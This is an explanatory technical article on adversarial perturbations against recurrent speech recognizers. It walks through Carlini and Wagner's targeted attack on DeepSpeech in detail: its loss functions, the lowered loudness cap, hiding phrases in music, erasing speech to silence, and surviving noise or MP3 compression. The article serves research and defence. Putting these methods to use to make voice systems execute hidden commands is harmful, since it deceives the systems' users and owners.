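# Adversarial robustness of recurrent speech transcription networks to imperceptible audio perturbations

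## How recurrent networks turn speech into text, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Many neural speech recognizers of the 2010s were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a vector of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. Like neural networks that classify images, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording that makes the network output wrong text while a person still hears the original speech. Someone who knows the network's parameters can compute one. In the best-known demonstration, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a recurrent transcriber called DeepSpeech output phrases they had chosen in advance.

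### From samples to features

One second of speech enters DeepSpeech as 16,000 samples. Each sample is a signed 16-bit integer, from −32,768 to 32,767, that records the sound wave's height at one instant. A fixed signal-processing step then converts the samples into a much shorter list of spectral features, which are the network's input.

The slide deck *BerlinNLP* lists the settings for Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, and the deck is also Mozilla's. A 25-millisecond window moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps, so each window covers 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next. The system keeps every second window, which leaves about 50 frames for each second of audio, the figure that Carlini and Wagner also give.

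Four operations then apply to each frame, which Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, lay out in order:

- A discrete Fourier transform measures how much energy the frame holds at each frequency.
- A mel filter bank adds up that energy in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does. The usual mel scale is m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. On this scale the range from 0 to about 1,770 Hz takes up as much room as the range from there to 8,000 Hz.
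- A logarithm compresses the energies, since perceived loudness grows far more slowly than physical intensity.
- A discrete cosine transform condenses the bands into a few coefficients, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients or MFCCs.

Mozilla keeps 26 coefficients per frame, which reduces the 16,000 samples to about 1,300 numbers. Many later systems skip the cosine transform and use the logarithms of the filter-bank energies directly. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) used 40 bands every 10 milliseconds, and *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) used 80 bands.

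Engineers design the MFCC step by hand, and training does not change it. But it offers no protection against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through both this step and the network, and so learned how each sample of the waveform affected the final text.

### The recurrent state and the LSTM

According to Mozilla's documentation page *DeepSpeech Model*, DeepSpeech has five hidden layers, and only the fourth is recurrent. The first layer takes the current frame and nine frames on each side. At 26 numbers per frame, that makes 19 × 26 = 494 numbers, spanning a little under 0.4 seconds. The second and third layers process each time step separately, so the network can use information from outside that window only through the fourth layer.

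In its simplest form a recurrent layer computes

h_t = g(W v_t + U h_{t−1} + b),

where v_t is the input at step t, h_{t−1} is the layer's own output one step earlier, W and U are learned weight matrices, b is a learned vector and g is a simple nonlinear function. The same weights apply at every step. Baidu's original *Deep Speech* (2014) used a layer of this plain kind, with g cutting values off below 0 and above 20 to stop them from exploding.

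Mozilla put long short-term memory units (LSTMs) in its place. An LSTM keeps a separate state vector s_t and controls it with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. Writing σ for the function that squashes any number into that range, and ⊙ for multiplication element by element, the update is:

- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i v_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)
- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f v_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)
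- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o v_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)
- state: s_t = f_t ⊙ s_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_s v_t + U_s h_{t−1} + b_s)
- output: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(s_t)

The version in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) also gives each gate a direct connection to the state. In the state equation, if an element of the forget gate stays at 0.99, 61% of the corresponding state value remains after 50 frames, which is one second of DeepSpeech audio. At 0.9, only 0.5% remains. The gates depend on the input, so the audio itself determines how long earlier audio affects the state.

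Baidu's recurrent layer and the one in Mozilla's slides are bidirectional. A second set of units runs from the end of the recording to the beginning, so every output can depend on the whole utterance, and the network can't transcribe while someone is still talking. Later DeepSpeech releases run forward only. The documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, describes DeepSpeech 0.6.1 as taking 16 frames at a time, along with the LSTM's state from the previous chunk.

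After the fifth layer, the network outputs a probability for each of 29 symbols at every frame: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no character. One second of speech becomes a table of 50 rows and 29 columns. Turning this table into text is a separate problem, because the network is not given any information about which frames belong to which letter.

### CTC: one symbol per frame

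Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method DeepSpeech uses, handles the missing alignment by allowing all possible alignments. An alignment assigns one symbol, either a character or a blank, to each frame. CTC collapses an alignment into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. A double letter therefore needs a blank between its two copies. If "–" is the blank, "h h e l – l o" collapses to "hello", while "h h e l l l o" collapses to "helo".

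The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame, and the probability of a text is the sum over every alignment that collapses to it. Take a toy recording of two frames and an alphabet of a, b and blank. In both frames let the network give a probability 0.4, b 0.1 and blank 0.5. Nine alignments are possible, and they collapse to five texts:

| Text | Alignments | Probability |
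|---|---|---|
| (empty) | – – | 0.25 |
| a | a a; a –; – a | 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.56 |
| b | b b; b –; – b | 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.11 |
| ab | a b | 0.04 |
| ba | b a | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, here the blank both times, and returns the empty text, even though "a" is more than twice as probable. Beam search usually avoids this mistake. It keeps a short list of candidate texts as it moves through the frames, and adds together the probabilities of all alignments that lead to the same candidate. It can also multiply in a score from a language model, a separate model of which word sequences are likely. The choice of decoder matters to an attacker because a perturbation barely large enough to change the greedy output may cause a different error under beam search, or leave the beam-search output unchanged.

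Listing every alignment quickly becomes impossible as the audio and text get longer. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, notes that a 50-letter text without repeats has almost 10⁴⁰ alignments with 100 frames. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame. In the toy example, the target for the text "a" becomes blank, a, blank. After the first frame, the running totals for these three positions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. After the second, the middle position's total is (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.36 and the last position's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. An alignment may end at either position, so the probability of "a" is 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, as in the table. For Hannun's case, this method takes about 10,000 small sums.

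Training minimises the CTC loss, −log P(text | audio), which is 0.58 for "a" in the example and 2.21 for "b" (natural logarithms). The loss has a gradient with respect to every input. The text in the loss does not have to be the correct transcript, so an attacker can substitute any sentence that fits in the available frames.

CTC also assumes that, once the encoder (the part of the network that processes the audio) has run, the symbol in one frame is independent of the symbols in the others. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple a" or "aaa". If the first output is "a", the system should make another "a" likely and an "r" unlikely, but plain CTC cannot do this. The assumption applies only to the outputs, so the frames in a recurrent encoder still influence each other through its state.

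### Attention and transducers: output that depends on earlier output

The attention encoder-decoder drops the independence assumption. In Chan and colleagues' model, Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS), a stack of bidirectional LSTMs reads the audio. Each of the upper three layers joins neighbouring steps in pairs, so the 100 frames in one second of audio become 12 or 13 vectors h_u. A two-layer LSTM decoder then produces the text one character at a time. Before each character, it compares its state s_i with every h_u, turns the scores into weights α_{i,u} that sum to 1, and forms the weighted average c_i = Σ_u α_{i,u} h_u. The next character's probabilities depend on s_i and c_i, and the decoder's next state depends on the character it has just output.

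That loop helps the model learn spelling and likely phrases, but it also means one mistake can lead to more. During ordinary training the decoder always receives the correct previous characters, while in use it receives its own. When Chan and colleagues replaced 10% of the training characters with the model's own guesses, the word error rate on a Google voice-search test fell from 16.2% to 14.1%. Unlike in CTC, the weights can go anywhere in the recording, and the transcript ends when the decoder outputs an end symbol, even if it hasn't attended to all the audio.

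Graves's transducer (RNN-T) sits between the two. One recurrent network, the transcription network, reads the audio and produces a vector f_t for each frame. Another, the prediction network, reads the text so far and produces a vector g_u after u symbols. The probability of symbol k at frame t is proportional to exp(f_t^k + g_u^k), where the superscript k marks the entry for that symbol. A blank now means "go to the next frame", and any other symbol extends the text without moving forward in the audio. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, give the example of the letters s, e, e over seven frames, where "– s – – – e e – – –" is one valid path, with seven blanks and three letters. The two e's need no blank between them. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) replaced the addition with a small network that combines the two networks'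 outputs, and later systems kept this design and called it the joint network.

A transducer therefore uses its own previous output, as LAS does, but it must go through the audio in order and account for every frame, as CTC does. An attack on CTC has to change the audio network's output in particular frames. An attack on LAS or a transducer may also succeed by pushing the decoder into a bad state and letting it continue from there.

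### Where recurrence remains

Little of this requires an LSTM. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe all three designs with an encoder that may be recurrent, convolutional or a transformer. A transformer uses attention weights to relate all positions in a sequence to one another and carries no state from frame to frame. The survey *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) already described a trend of transformers replacing LSTMs in both attention models and transducers.

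Recurrent audio encoders now seem to have been almost entirely replaced. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 transcription systems in an update dated 27 March 2026. Among the open models, it counts 28 encoders based on the Conformer (a transformer with convolution layers added), 25 based on OpenAI's transformer model Whisper, 15 that first learned from unlabelled audio, and 10 custom designs, with some hybrids counted twice. It has no category for recurrent encoders, although the custom designs may include one. It lists no architectures for the proprietary systems in its main results.

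Transducers still use recurrence in the prediction network, the part that processes text. NVIDIA's Parakeet models are a prominent example. Hugging Face's *Parakeet* documentation describes models that combine a Conformer-type encoder with a CTC output, a transducer, or a "token-and-duration" transducer (TDT), which also predicts how many frames to skip. NVIDIA lists August 2025 as the release date for the third version of its TDT model, which has 600 million parameters. The model card doesn't detail the prediction network, but code in Firefox's source tree, viewable on Searchfox, shows an embedding table followed by a two-layer LSTM. A conversion of the model for Apple devices, *Parakeet-TDT-0.6B*, has the same two layers, each 640 units wide. Those widths imply about 6.6 million LSTM weights, or roughly 1% of the model.

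This model is still competitive. In the leaderboard's English results, its second version has an average word error rate of 6.05%, compared with 5.42% for the best system. It transcribes 3,390 seconds of audio per second of computing, while the best system transcribes 525.

The LSTM that reads the text is also optional. In *Massive End-to-end Models for Short Search Queries* (2023), a Google paper, the prediction network is a lookup table that depends only on the last two symbols. With a Conformer encoder, such a "recurrent neural network transducer" has no recurrent layers.

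| Design | Recurrent parts in early systems | Common form in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | Audio encoder | Conformer or self-supervised encoder, no recurrence |
| Attention encoder-decoder | Audio encoder and text decoder | Conformer or Whisper encoder with transformer decoder, no recurrence |
| Transducer | Transcription network and prediction network | Conformer encoder; LSTM prediction network in Parakeet |

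Design names such as LAS, transducer and CTC are a poor guide to what an experiment tested. Lu and colleagues attacked one model of each design, but all three had the same Conformer encoder, and only the LAS and transducer decoders used an LSTM, so comparing the models cannot show what a recurrent audio encoder contributes. That requires a comparison like the one in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), which included both LSTM and transformer versions of the LAS and CTC designs.

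### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Let x be a recording and C(x) the text that a system returns for it. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each audio sample in x, computed so that C(x + δ) is wrong although x + δ sounds like x. A computer can quickly check whether the text is wrong, but whether the two recordings sound alike depends on human listeners, and most experiments limit the size of δ instead of testing this.

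Finding δ is training turned around. Training holds the recordings fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the recording, typically by minimising

loss(x + δ, t) + c·size(δ),

where t is the text the attacker wants and the constant c sets how much a larger perturbation costs. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack has no t, and raises the loss on the correct text instead, so that any error will do.

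Researchers disagree about how much untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner regard them as mostly uninteresting for speech, since making a system write "test sentense" for "test sentence" barely helps an adversary. Lu and colleagues add that such an attack can raise the error count by inserting random words while leaving much of the real sentence intact. Olivier and Raj still include untargeted attacks, as a form of denial of service. A transcript that is wrong throughout is useless to its owner even if the attacker didn't choose the words. Both positions seem right about different cases, and the error count alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

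Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit audio and observe the output. Abdullah and colleagues describe two black-box methods. The attacker can estimate the gradients from many slightly different queries, or train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the result transfers to the target. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate perturbations and keeps the best, needs no gradients.

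A third assumption is that the attacker can feed altered files directly into the model, as Carlini and Wagner did. An attacker who has to play the sound through a loudspeaker, across a room and into someone else's microphone faces a harder problem, and an attack that works with files may not work under those conditions.

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of transcription quality is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. If the reference is "turn off the kitchen light", the transcripts "turn on the kitchen light" and "turn of the kitchen light" both have a WER of 1/5, or 20%. WER counts both errors equally, regardless of their consequences, even though only the first reverses the command.

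Insertions can push the word error rate above 100%. If a system transcribes "call home" as "cancel all my orders", it makes two substitutions and two insertions against a two-word reference, which gives a rate of 200%. One untargeted attack by Lu and colleagues raised their CTC model's rate to 121.2% on the harder of two standard test sets.

For targeted attacks, WER can be measured against either what the person said or the attacker's sentence. A strong attack gives a high WER against the person's words and a low WER against the attacker's sentence. Olivier and Raj use the person's words as the reference for untargeted attacks and the attacker's sentence for targeted ones.

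Targeted attacks are also measured by their success rate, the share of recordings transcribed as the attacker's sentence. Carlini and Wagner count a success only when the transcript matches the target to the character. By that standard, an attack that gets one letter wrong in a ten-word target fails, although its WER against the target is only 10%. The Open ASR Leaderboard removes punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardises spelling before it computes WER. This is reasonable for comparing products, but it would ignore some errors that an exact match counts.

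### Measuring the size of the change

Two measures of loudness dominate the literature. Both are in decibels, and they are easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks:

relative level = 20 log₁₀(max|δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max|x|).

A perturbation quieter than the speech gets a negative number, and more negative means quieter. Olivier and Raj use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energy over the whole recording:

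SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂),

where ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. Here a higher number means a quieter perturbation. (The formula printed in their paper has the 20 inside the logarithm, but the limits they set on δ follow the standard form above.)

Relative level compares the peaks of the perturbation and the speech, while SNR compares their power. A relative level of −31 dB, the average in Carlini and Wagner's first experiment, can therefore correspond to an SNR well below 31 dB. Suppose the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, which gives a relative level of 20 log₁₀(282/10,000) = −31 dB. Speech has brief peaks and many quiet stretches, so its root-mean-square value might be only 1,000. If the perturbation is a steady tone, its root-mean-square value is about 200. Both signals have the same number of samples, so the SNR is 20 log₁₀(1,000/200),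 or about 14 dB.

The 17 dB difference arises because the speech's peak is 20 dB above its root-mean-square value, while the tone's peak is only 3 dB above its own. Replacing the tone with a click, a single sample of height 282 in one second of silence, leaves the relative level at −31 dB but raises the SNR to 53 dB.

As rules of thumb, Olivier and Raj take 20 dB of SNR as the point where noise stops disturbing comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as an estimate of "imperceptible". The tone's SNR is below 20 dB and the click's is well above the 30 to 40 dB range, although the peak measure is the same for both. Comparing results in relative level with results in SNR requires recomputing one of the two from the audio files.

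Neither measure establishes what a person hears. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that theirs may be imperfect, and Olivier and Raj call their own thresholds approximate because human perception does not follow such norms closely. Each measure reduces a whole recording to one number, so a hiss in a pause between words counts the same as an equally strong hiss under a loud vowel. A listener may well notice only the hiss in the pause, because loud sound masks quieter sound close to it in time and frequency.

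## The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

By 2017 researchers could make a recurrent network transcribe speech wrongly, but they could not make it output any transcription they chose. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) came closest in *Houdini*. They attacked a network that resembled Baidu's Deep Speech 2. It had two convolutional layers followed by seven bidirectional LSTM layers, and was trained with CTC.

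Their idea was to attack the word error rate itself, since the CTC loss is only a stand-in for it. The difficulty is that the word error rate is a count. A slight change to the audio usually leaves it where it was, and then one more slight change moves it by a whole word, so it has no useful gradient. Cisse and colleagues multiplied it by a quantity that does have one:

Houdini loss = P[γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)] · WER(ŷ, y)

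Here y is the correct text, ŷ is a competing text, g is the network's score for a text given the audio x, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The probability rises smoothly as the score of ŷ approaches and then exceeds that of y, so an attacker can follow its gradient.

This worked well for untargeted attacks. The network had a word error rate of 12% on ordinary speech. With the smallest perturbations that Cisse and colleagues tried, an attack on the CTC loss raised the rate to 20%, and an attack on the Houdini loss to 46.5%. With the largest perturbations, the rates were 68% and 96.1%, respectively.

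Targeted attacks were much less successful. Cisse and colleagues tried to make a clip of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" transcribe as the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which was closer to the target but did not match it. When the target sounded very different from the speech, the transcript was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognizers than on vision systems.

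In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output target transcriptions very different from the original ones, which the earlier Houdini attack had failed to do. Their first successful attack used the ordinary CTC loss, which had done worse than Houdini in the untargeted tests, so a better loss function can't explain their success. Longer and more careful optimisation probably explains it, although they also attacked a different network.

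### Which DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack targeted Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The FAQ on the project's wiki describes the code as a variation of the first Deep Speech paper. Carlini and Wagner's decibel figures compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the original audio. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, a 2021 paper on defences, mistakenly calls the network DeepSpeech2 and gives the perturbations a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energies, of 30 to 40 dB.

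According to Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017), the first release of DeepSpeech had over 120 million parameters and a word error rate of 6.5% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. Before the team built a language model into the decoder, the rate was 16%. Carlini and Wagner define the system's output as the text with the highest CTC probability, with no language-model score, so their method targets the acoustic network. The repository of Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* lists the project as discontinued and became read-only on 19 June 2025.

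### From a goal to a loss function

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation δ that makes C(x + δ) equal the target text t while keeping every sample of x + δ within the 16-bit range. Gradient descent can't use the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the transcript is a string and doesn't show whether a failed perturbation is getting closer to the target. The CTC loss does show this, because it falls smoothly as the target becomes more probable. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with the CTC loss, which they minimise together with the size of δ.

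The replacement is imperfect because the transcript can be correct long before the CTC loss reaches zero, the value that guarantees the target text. In the two-frame example of the previous section, "a" was the most probable text at a loss of 0.58. In one attack that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript became correct only once the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 gives the target a probability of about 0.00005, which is enough if every other text is less probable. Once the transcript is correct, lowering the loss further requires extra perturbation without benefiting the attacker.

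The choice of size measure causes a second problem. Carlini and Wagner report the peak of δ, but a peak is awkward to minimise. Its gradient involves only the loudest sample, and when the optimiser turns that sample down, another becomes the loudest. They found that the process often oscillated around a solution without settling. So they penalise the energy of the whole perturbation and handle the peak with a cap:

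minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ,

where c sets the weight of the CTC loss, dB_x(δ) is the relative level and τ is the highest level allowed. The cap starts high enough for the attack to succeed easily. After each success the attacker lowers τ and continues from the current δ, until the optimiser finds no further solution. A restatement in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) drops the energy term and keeps only the CTC loss and the cap.

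Carlini and Wagner's code for DeepSpeech 0.4.1 shows roughly how the attack lowers the cap on the perturbation's peak, though they warn that it is not the code behind the paper. The program checks the transcript every ten steps. If the transcript matches the target, the program saves the audio and multiplies the cap by 0.8, a reduction of 1.9 dB. If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the cap starts at 2,000 (−14 dB relative to the speech), nine successes lower the cap to 268 (about −31 dB). A run therefore produces a working example early, and the remaining steps are used to make it quieter. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), which reran the attack on the same DeepSpeech version, accordingly records both the first successful step and the best one.

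### Gradients down to the waveform

Every step of the optimisation needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each audio sample, and there are 16,000 samples per second. The network's layers are differentiable because training requires it. The released code repeats DeepSpeech's feature extraction in TensorFlow, the library that also computes the network's gradients. It subtracts 97% of the previous sample from each sample, cuts the result into windows of 512 samples that start 320 samples apart, and computes the MFCCs from these windows, using only differentiable operations.

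The windows overlap, so each sample affects one or two feature frames. Each of those frames is part of the network's 19-frame input at up to 19 time steps, and the bidirectional LSTM can carry the effect from there to every other step of the clip. Backpropagation works backward along all these paths and uses the chain rule to add up their effects, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each sample increases.

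Earlier researchers had built hidden voice commands one frame at a time. These commands sound like noise to people but like speech to a recognizer. Carlini and Wagner instead adjust the whole clip at once. They use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, for at most 5,000 steps. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card, and processing ten at once cut that to a few minutes each. In a talk on the paper, Carlini and Wagner say that a perturbation can stop working when the program rounds the samples to whole numbers to save the file, so they add random noise during the optimisation to keep the perturbation from depending on exact values.

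The attack needs a differentiable path from the waveform to the loss, but the network does not have to be recurrent. Researchers later applied the method to transformers.

### A second stage that stops when it has won

Minimising the CTC loss makes the network more certain of every part of the target transcript. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the network already outputs "ABCX". Only the X has to change, but the optimiser also makes the network more certain of the A. The second stage of their attack uses a loss that ignores any frame where the target symbol already has the highest score.

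For one frame, let y_k be the network's score for symbol k, and let s be the symbol the attacker wants there. The loss is

ℓ(y, s) = max( max_{k≠s} y_k − y_s, 0 ).

It measures how far the score for s falls below the highest competing score, and it is zero once s scores highest. Both the preprint and the workshop version by Carlini and Wagner print the subtraction in reverse, as y_s minus the highest competing score. That must be a slip, since their next sentence describes the behaviour of the corrected formula. Suppose the attacker wants "a" in a frame where "a" scores 0.4 and the blank scores 0.5. The corrected loss is 0.1, and it drops to zero when "a" scores higher than the blank. The printed formula gives zero while "a" scores lower and a positive penalty once it scores higher, so minimising it would work against the attacker.

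A loss for each frame requires a decision about which symbol belongs in which frame. There are far too many alignments to try them all. Carlini and Wagner first run the CTC attack, read off the most likely symbol in each frame of the result, and fix that alignment, π. They then start from the perturbation they already have and minimise

‖δ‖₂² + Σ_i c_i · ℓ(f(x + δ)_i, π_i), subject to dB_x(δ) < τ,

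where f(x + δ)_i is the network's output at frame i. The separate weights c_i are there because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight would have to be large enough for the most stubborn character, and the attacker would then push harder than necessary everywhere else.

The attack that achieves this saving is guaranteed to succeed only against greedy decoding. Under beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. The blank had the highest probability in both frames, so an attacker who wanted the empty text would have had a loss of zero and stopped, yet beam search would have returned "a".

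### What the attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner's main test used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. For each clip, they chose ten incorrect transcripts as targets, at random from those that were theoretically possible to reach. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded.

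The 100% success rate is less informative than it seems because the method sets no fixed limit on loudness. It starts with a loud perturbation and reduces the volume only after the attack works. The rate does show that the attack worked on every tested pair of clip and target, including pairs that sounded nothing alike. The loudness required for the attack to work is a more useful result.

| Task | Mean relative level | Peak of δ as a share of the source's peak |
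|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, second stage (greedy decoding only) | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB (a bound, not a mean) | under 0.6% |

Carlini and Wagner compare the mean difference of 31 dB to that between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The 95% interval was wide, from −15 to −45 dB, so the perturbation's peak was anywhere from 18% to 0.6% of the speech's peak. The abstract describes the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar", which probably comes from squaring the average ratio, since 0.028² is about 0.0008. That figure describes power rather than audibility. On their demonstration page, Carlini and Wagner call the difference subtle but ask visitors to listen closely for it, and *Perceptual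 Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) warns that a successful attack of this kind can leave audible artefacts.

Longer targets required slightly louder perturbations, by about 0.1 dB per additional character. A target 30 characters longer therefore needed roughly 3 dB more, or a peak about 40% higher. Longer source clips were easier to attack. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel out, but Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically. In their talk, they made DeepSpeech transcribe a ten-word clip, "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", as the first 36 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

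An attack can make DeepSpeech transcribe at most one character per frame, or 50 per second. Ordinary speech at 150 words a minute contains about 15 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached the limit with a mean distortion of −18 dB. A text with a character in every frame leaves no room for blanks, so it has only one possible alignment, and the second-stage loss can be used without a preliminary CTC attack. Such a text also can't contain a double letter, because CTC needs a blank between repeated characters.

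Carlini and Wagner used the same technique on music, but ran it for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They started from five-second classical clips without any speech. One example on their page is a few seconds of a Bach cello suite that DeepSpeech transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music". They describe the distortion as slightly larger than for speech, but this understates the increase from −31 dB to −20 dB, which is a factor of 3.5 in peak amplitude.

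### Why erasing is cheaper than writing

Silence was by far the easiest target. At less than −45 dB, Carlini and Wagner could make any phrase disappear from the transcript. They count an output as silent if every frame is either a blank or a space, and use a version of the frame-by-frame loss that accepts both. (The printed formula for this loss has the same reversed sign.)

The CTC output suggests why a small perturbation is enough to make the network transcribe speech as silence. A CTC network typically gives the blank the highest probability in many frames even while someone is talking, with letters appearing as short spikes in between. Frames where a blank or a space is already the most probable symbol need no change. In the rest, the attacker only has to lower the top letter's probability until the blank is more probable. Producing new text is harder because the attacker has to make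 particular letters more probable than every other symbol, in the right order, and some of them may start with a probability close to zero.

Carlini and Wagner use the silence result to explain part of the length effect. With a long recording, an attacker can delete the unwanted sounds and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. To turn "first open" into "stop", for example, the attacker could in principle keep the "st" and the "op" and silence the rest. A short recording has fewer sounds to keep, so the attacker has to create the missing characters. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by checking which of the original letters survive in successful attacks.

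### Barely successful perturbations are fragile

The method keeps lowering the cap until the attack fails, so it ends with audio that only just produces the target transcript. Carlini and Wagner found that adding slight random noise to such audio removes the target transcript, even when the noise is too weak to change the transcript of normal speech.

An attacker can make adversarial audio more durable by accepting a louder perturbation. To make the audio withstand random noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner optimised for a more confident result and used expectation over transformation, a technique that lowers the average loss over many random alterations of the input instead of the loss on a single file. The perturbation grew by about 10 dB. The same increase would raise the −31 dB average to about −21 dB and make the peak about three times as high.

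MP3 compression is harder to account for because its rounding steps have no useful derivative. Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression when computing the transcript but computed the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. Individual steps are then often slightly wrong, but the errors average out over many steps. This made the perturbation about 15 dB louder, which would bring the average to −16 dB. They do not say how many clips they used for either estimate. None of the paper's examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, so Carlini and Wagner called the practical threat limited.

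### Why one gradient step is not enough

On images, an attacker can often succeed with a single step. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the same small amount ε in the direction that lowers the loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, t)).

The fast-gradient method works to the extent that the network behaves like a linear function near the original recording, so that the slope there still holds at the end of the step. It failed for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from an original recording, one in the fast-gradient direction and the other towards an adversarial example they had already found by iterative optimisation. The loss initially fell faster along the fast-gradient line, but then levelled off. It started falling more slowly along the other line but eventually became low enough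 for the target text to appear.

A straight path to the target existed, but the gradient at the original recording did not point along it, so the optimiser had to keep recomputing the gradient to find the path. Untargeted attacks are easier because almost any direction that disturbs the transcript works. A single step did cause errors, though iterative optimisation caused them with less distortion.

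In their talk, Carlini and Wagner said that most findings about adversarial images carry over to audio with little modification. The main exception is the failure of the single-step attack, which they attribute to the combination of nonlinear feature extraction and many successive LSTM steps. They did not test the two causes separately, for example by running the same attack on a network without recurrence or on one that reads the waveform directly.

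## Why a small change can steer a recurrent network

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a quiet perturbation can change a transcript so much. Two could apply to any deep network, namely that many tiny changes add up and that models rely on parts of the speech signal that people do not need. The other two require a recurrent state. A change early in a recording can affect what the network does much later, and a repeating perturbation may work because the network uses the same weights at every step.

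### Many tiny changes add up

Consider a model much simpler than a transcriber. It multiplies each audio sample x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each sample by at most ε, the score rises most when every change has the same sign as its weight. Each sample then contributes ε|w_i|, for a total of

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁.

Random noise of the same size does far less. If each sample moves by +ε or −ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) change in the score is

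ε√(w₁² + w₂² + …) = ε‖w‖₂.

With n equal weights, the ratio between these two totals is √n. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so the ratio is about 126, and random noise would have to be 42 dB louder to move the score as far. Equal weights give the attacker the largest ratio. If only 1,000 of the 16,000 samples had any weight, the ratio would be about 32.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) partly attributes the weakness of many machine-learning models to this "underlying linearity". It attacks recurrent networks by unfolding them, writing out one copy of the layer for each time step so that the loop becomes an ordinary deep network. The linearity argument then applies to recurrent networks as it does to others.

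DeepSpeech behaves linearly only over short distances, which is why a single gradient step could not produce a chosen transcript. In their survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude from the DeepSpeech attack that linearity does not hold for audio. That goes a little too far, since each step of the attack still relies on a linear approximation, with the gradient at the current point as w. Accumulation explains why a step along the gradient has a much larger effect than noise of the same loudness, but not why a long series of such steps ends at the target text.

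Recurrence increases the number of samples that can affect one output. Without its recurrent layer, DeepSpeech would compute the scores for each frame from a window of about 6,200 samples, which limits the ratio to 79. A bidirectional layer lets the whole recording affect every frame's scores. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, which raises the limit to 400, a gain of up to 14 dB for the attacker. The real gain is probably smaller, since distant samples tend to have less weight. A transformer that attends to the whole recording also lets every sample affect each output, without recurrence.

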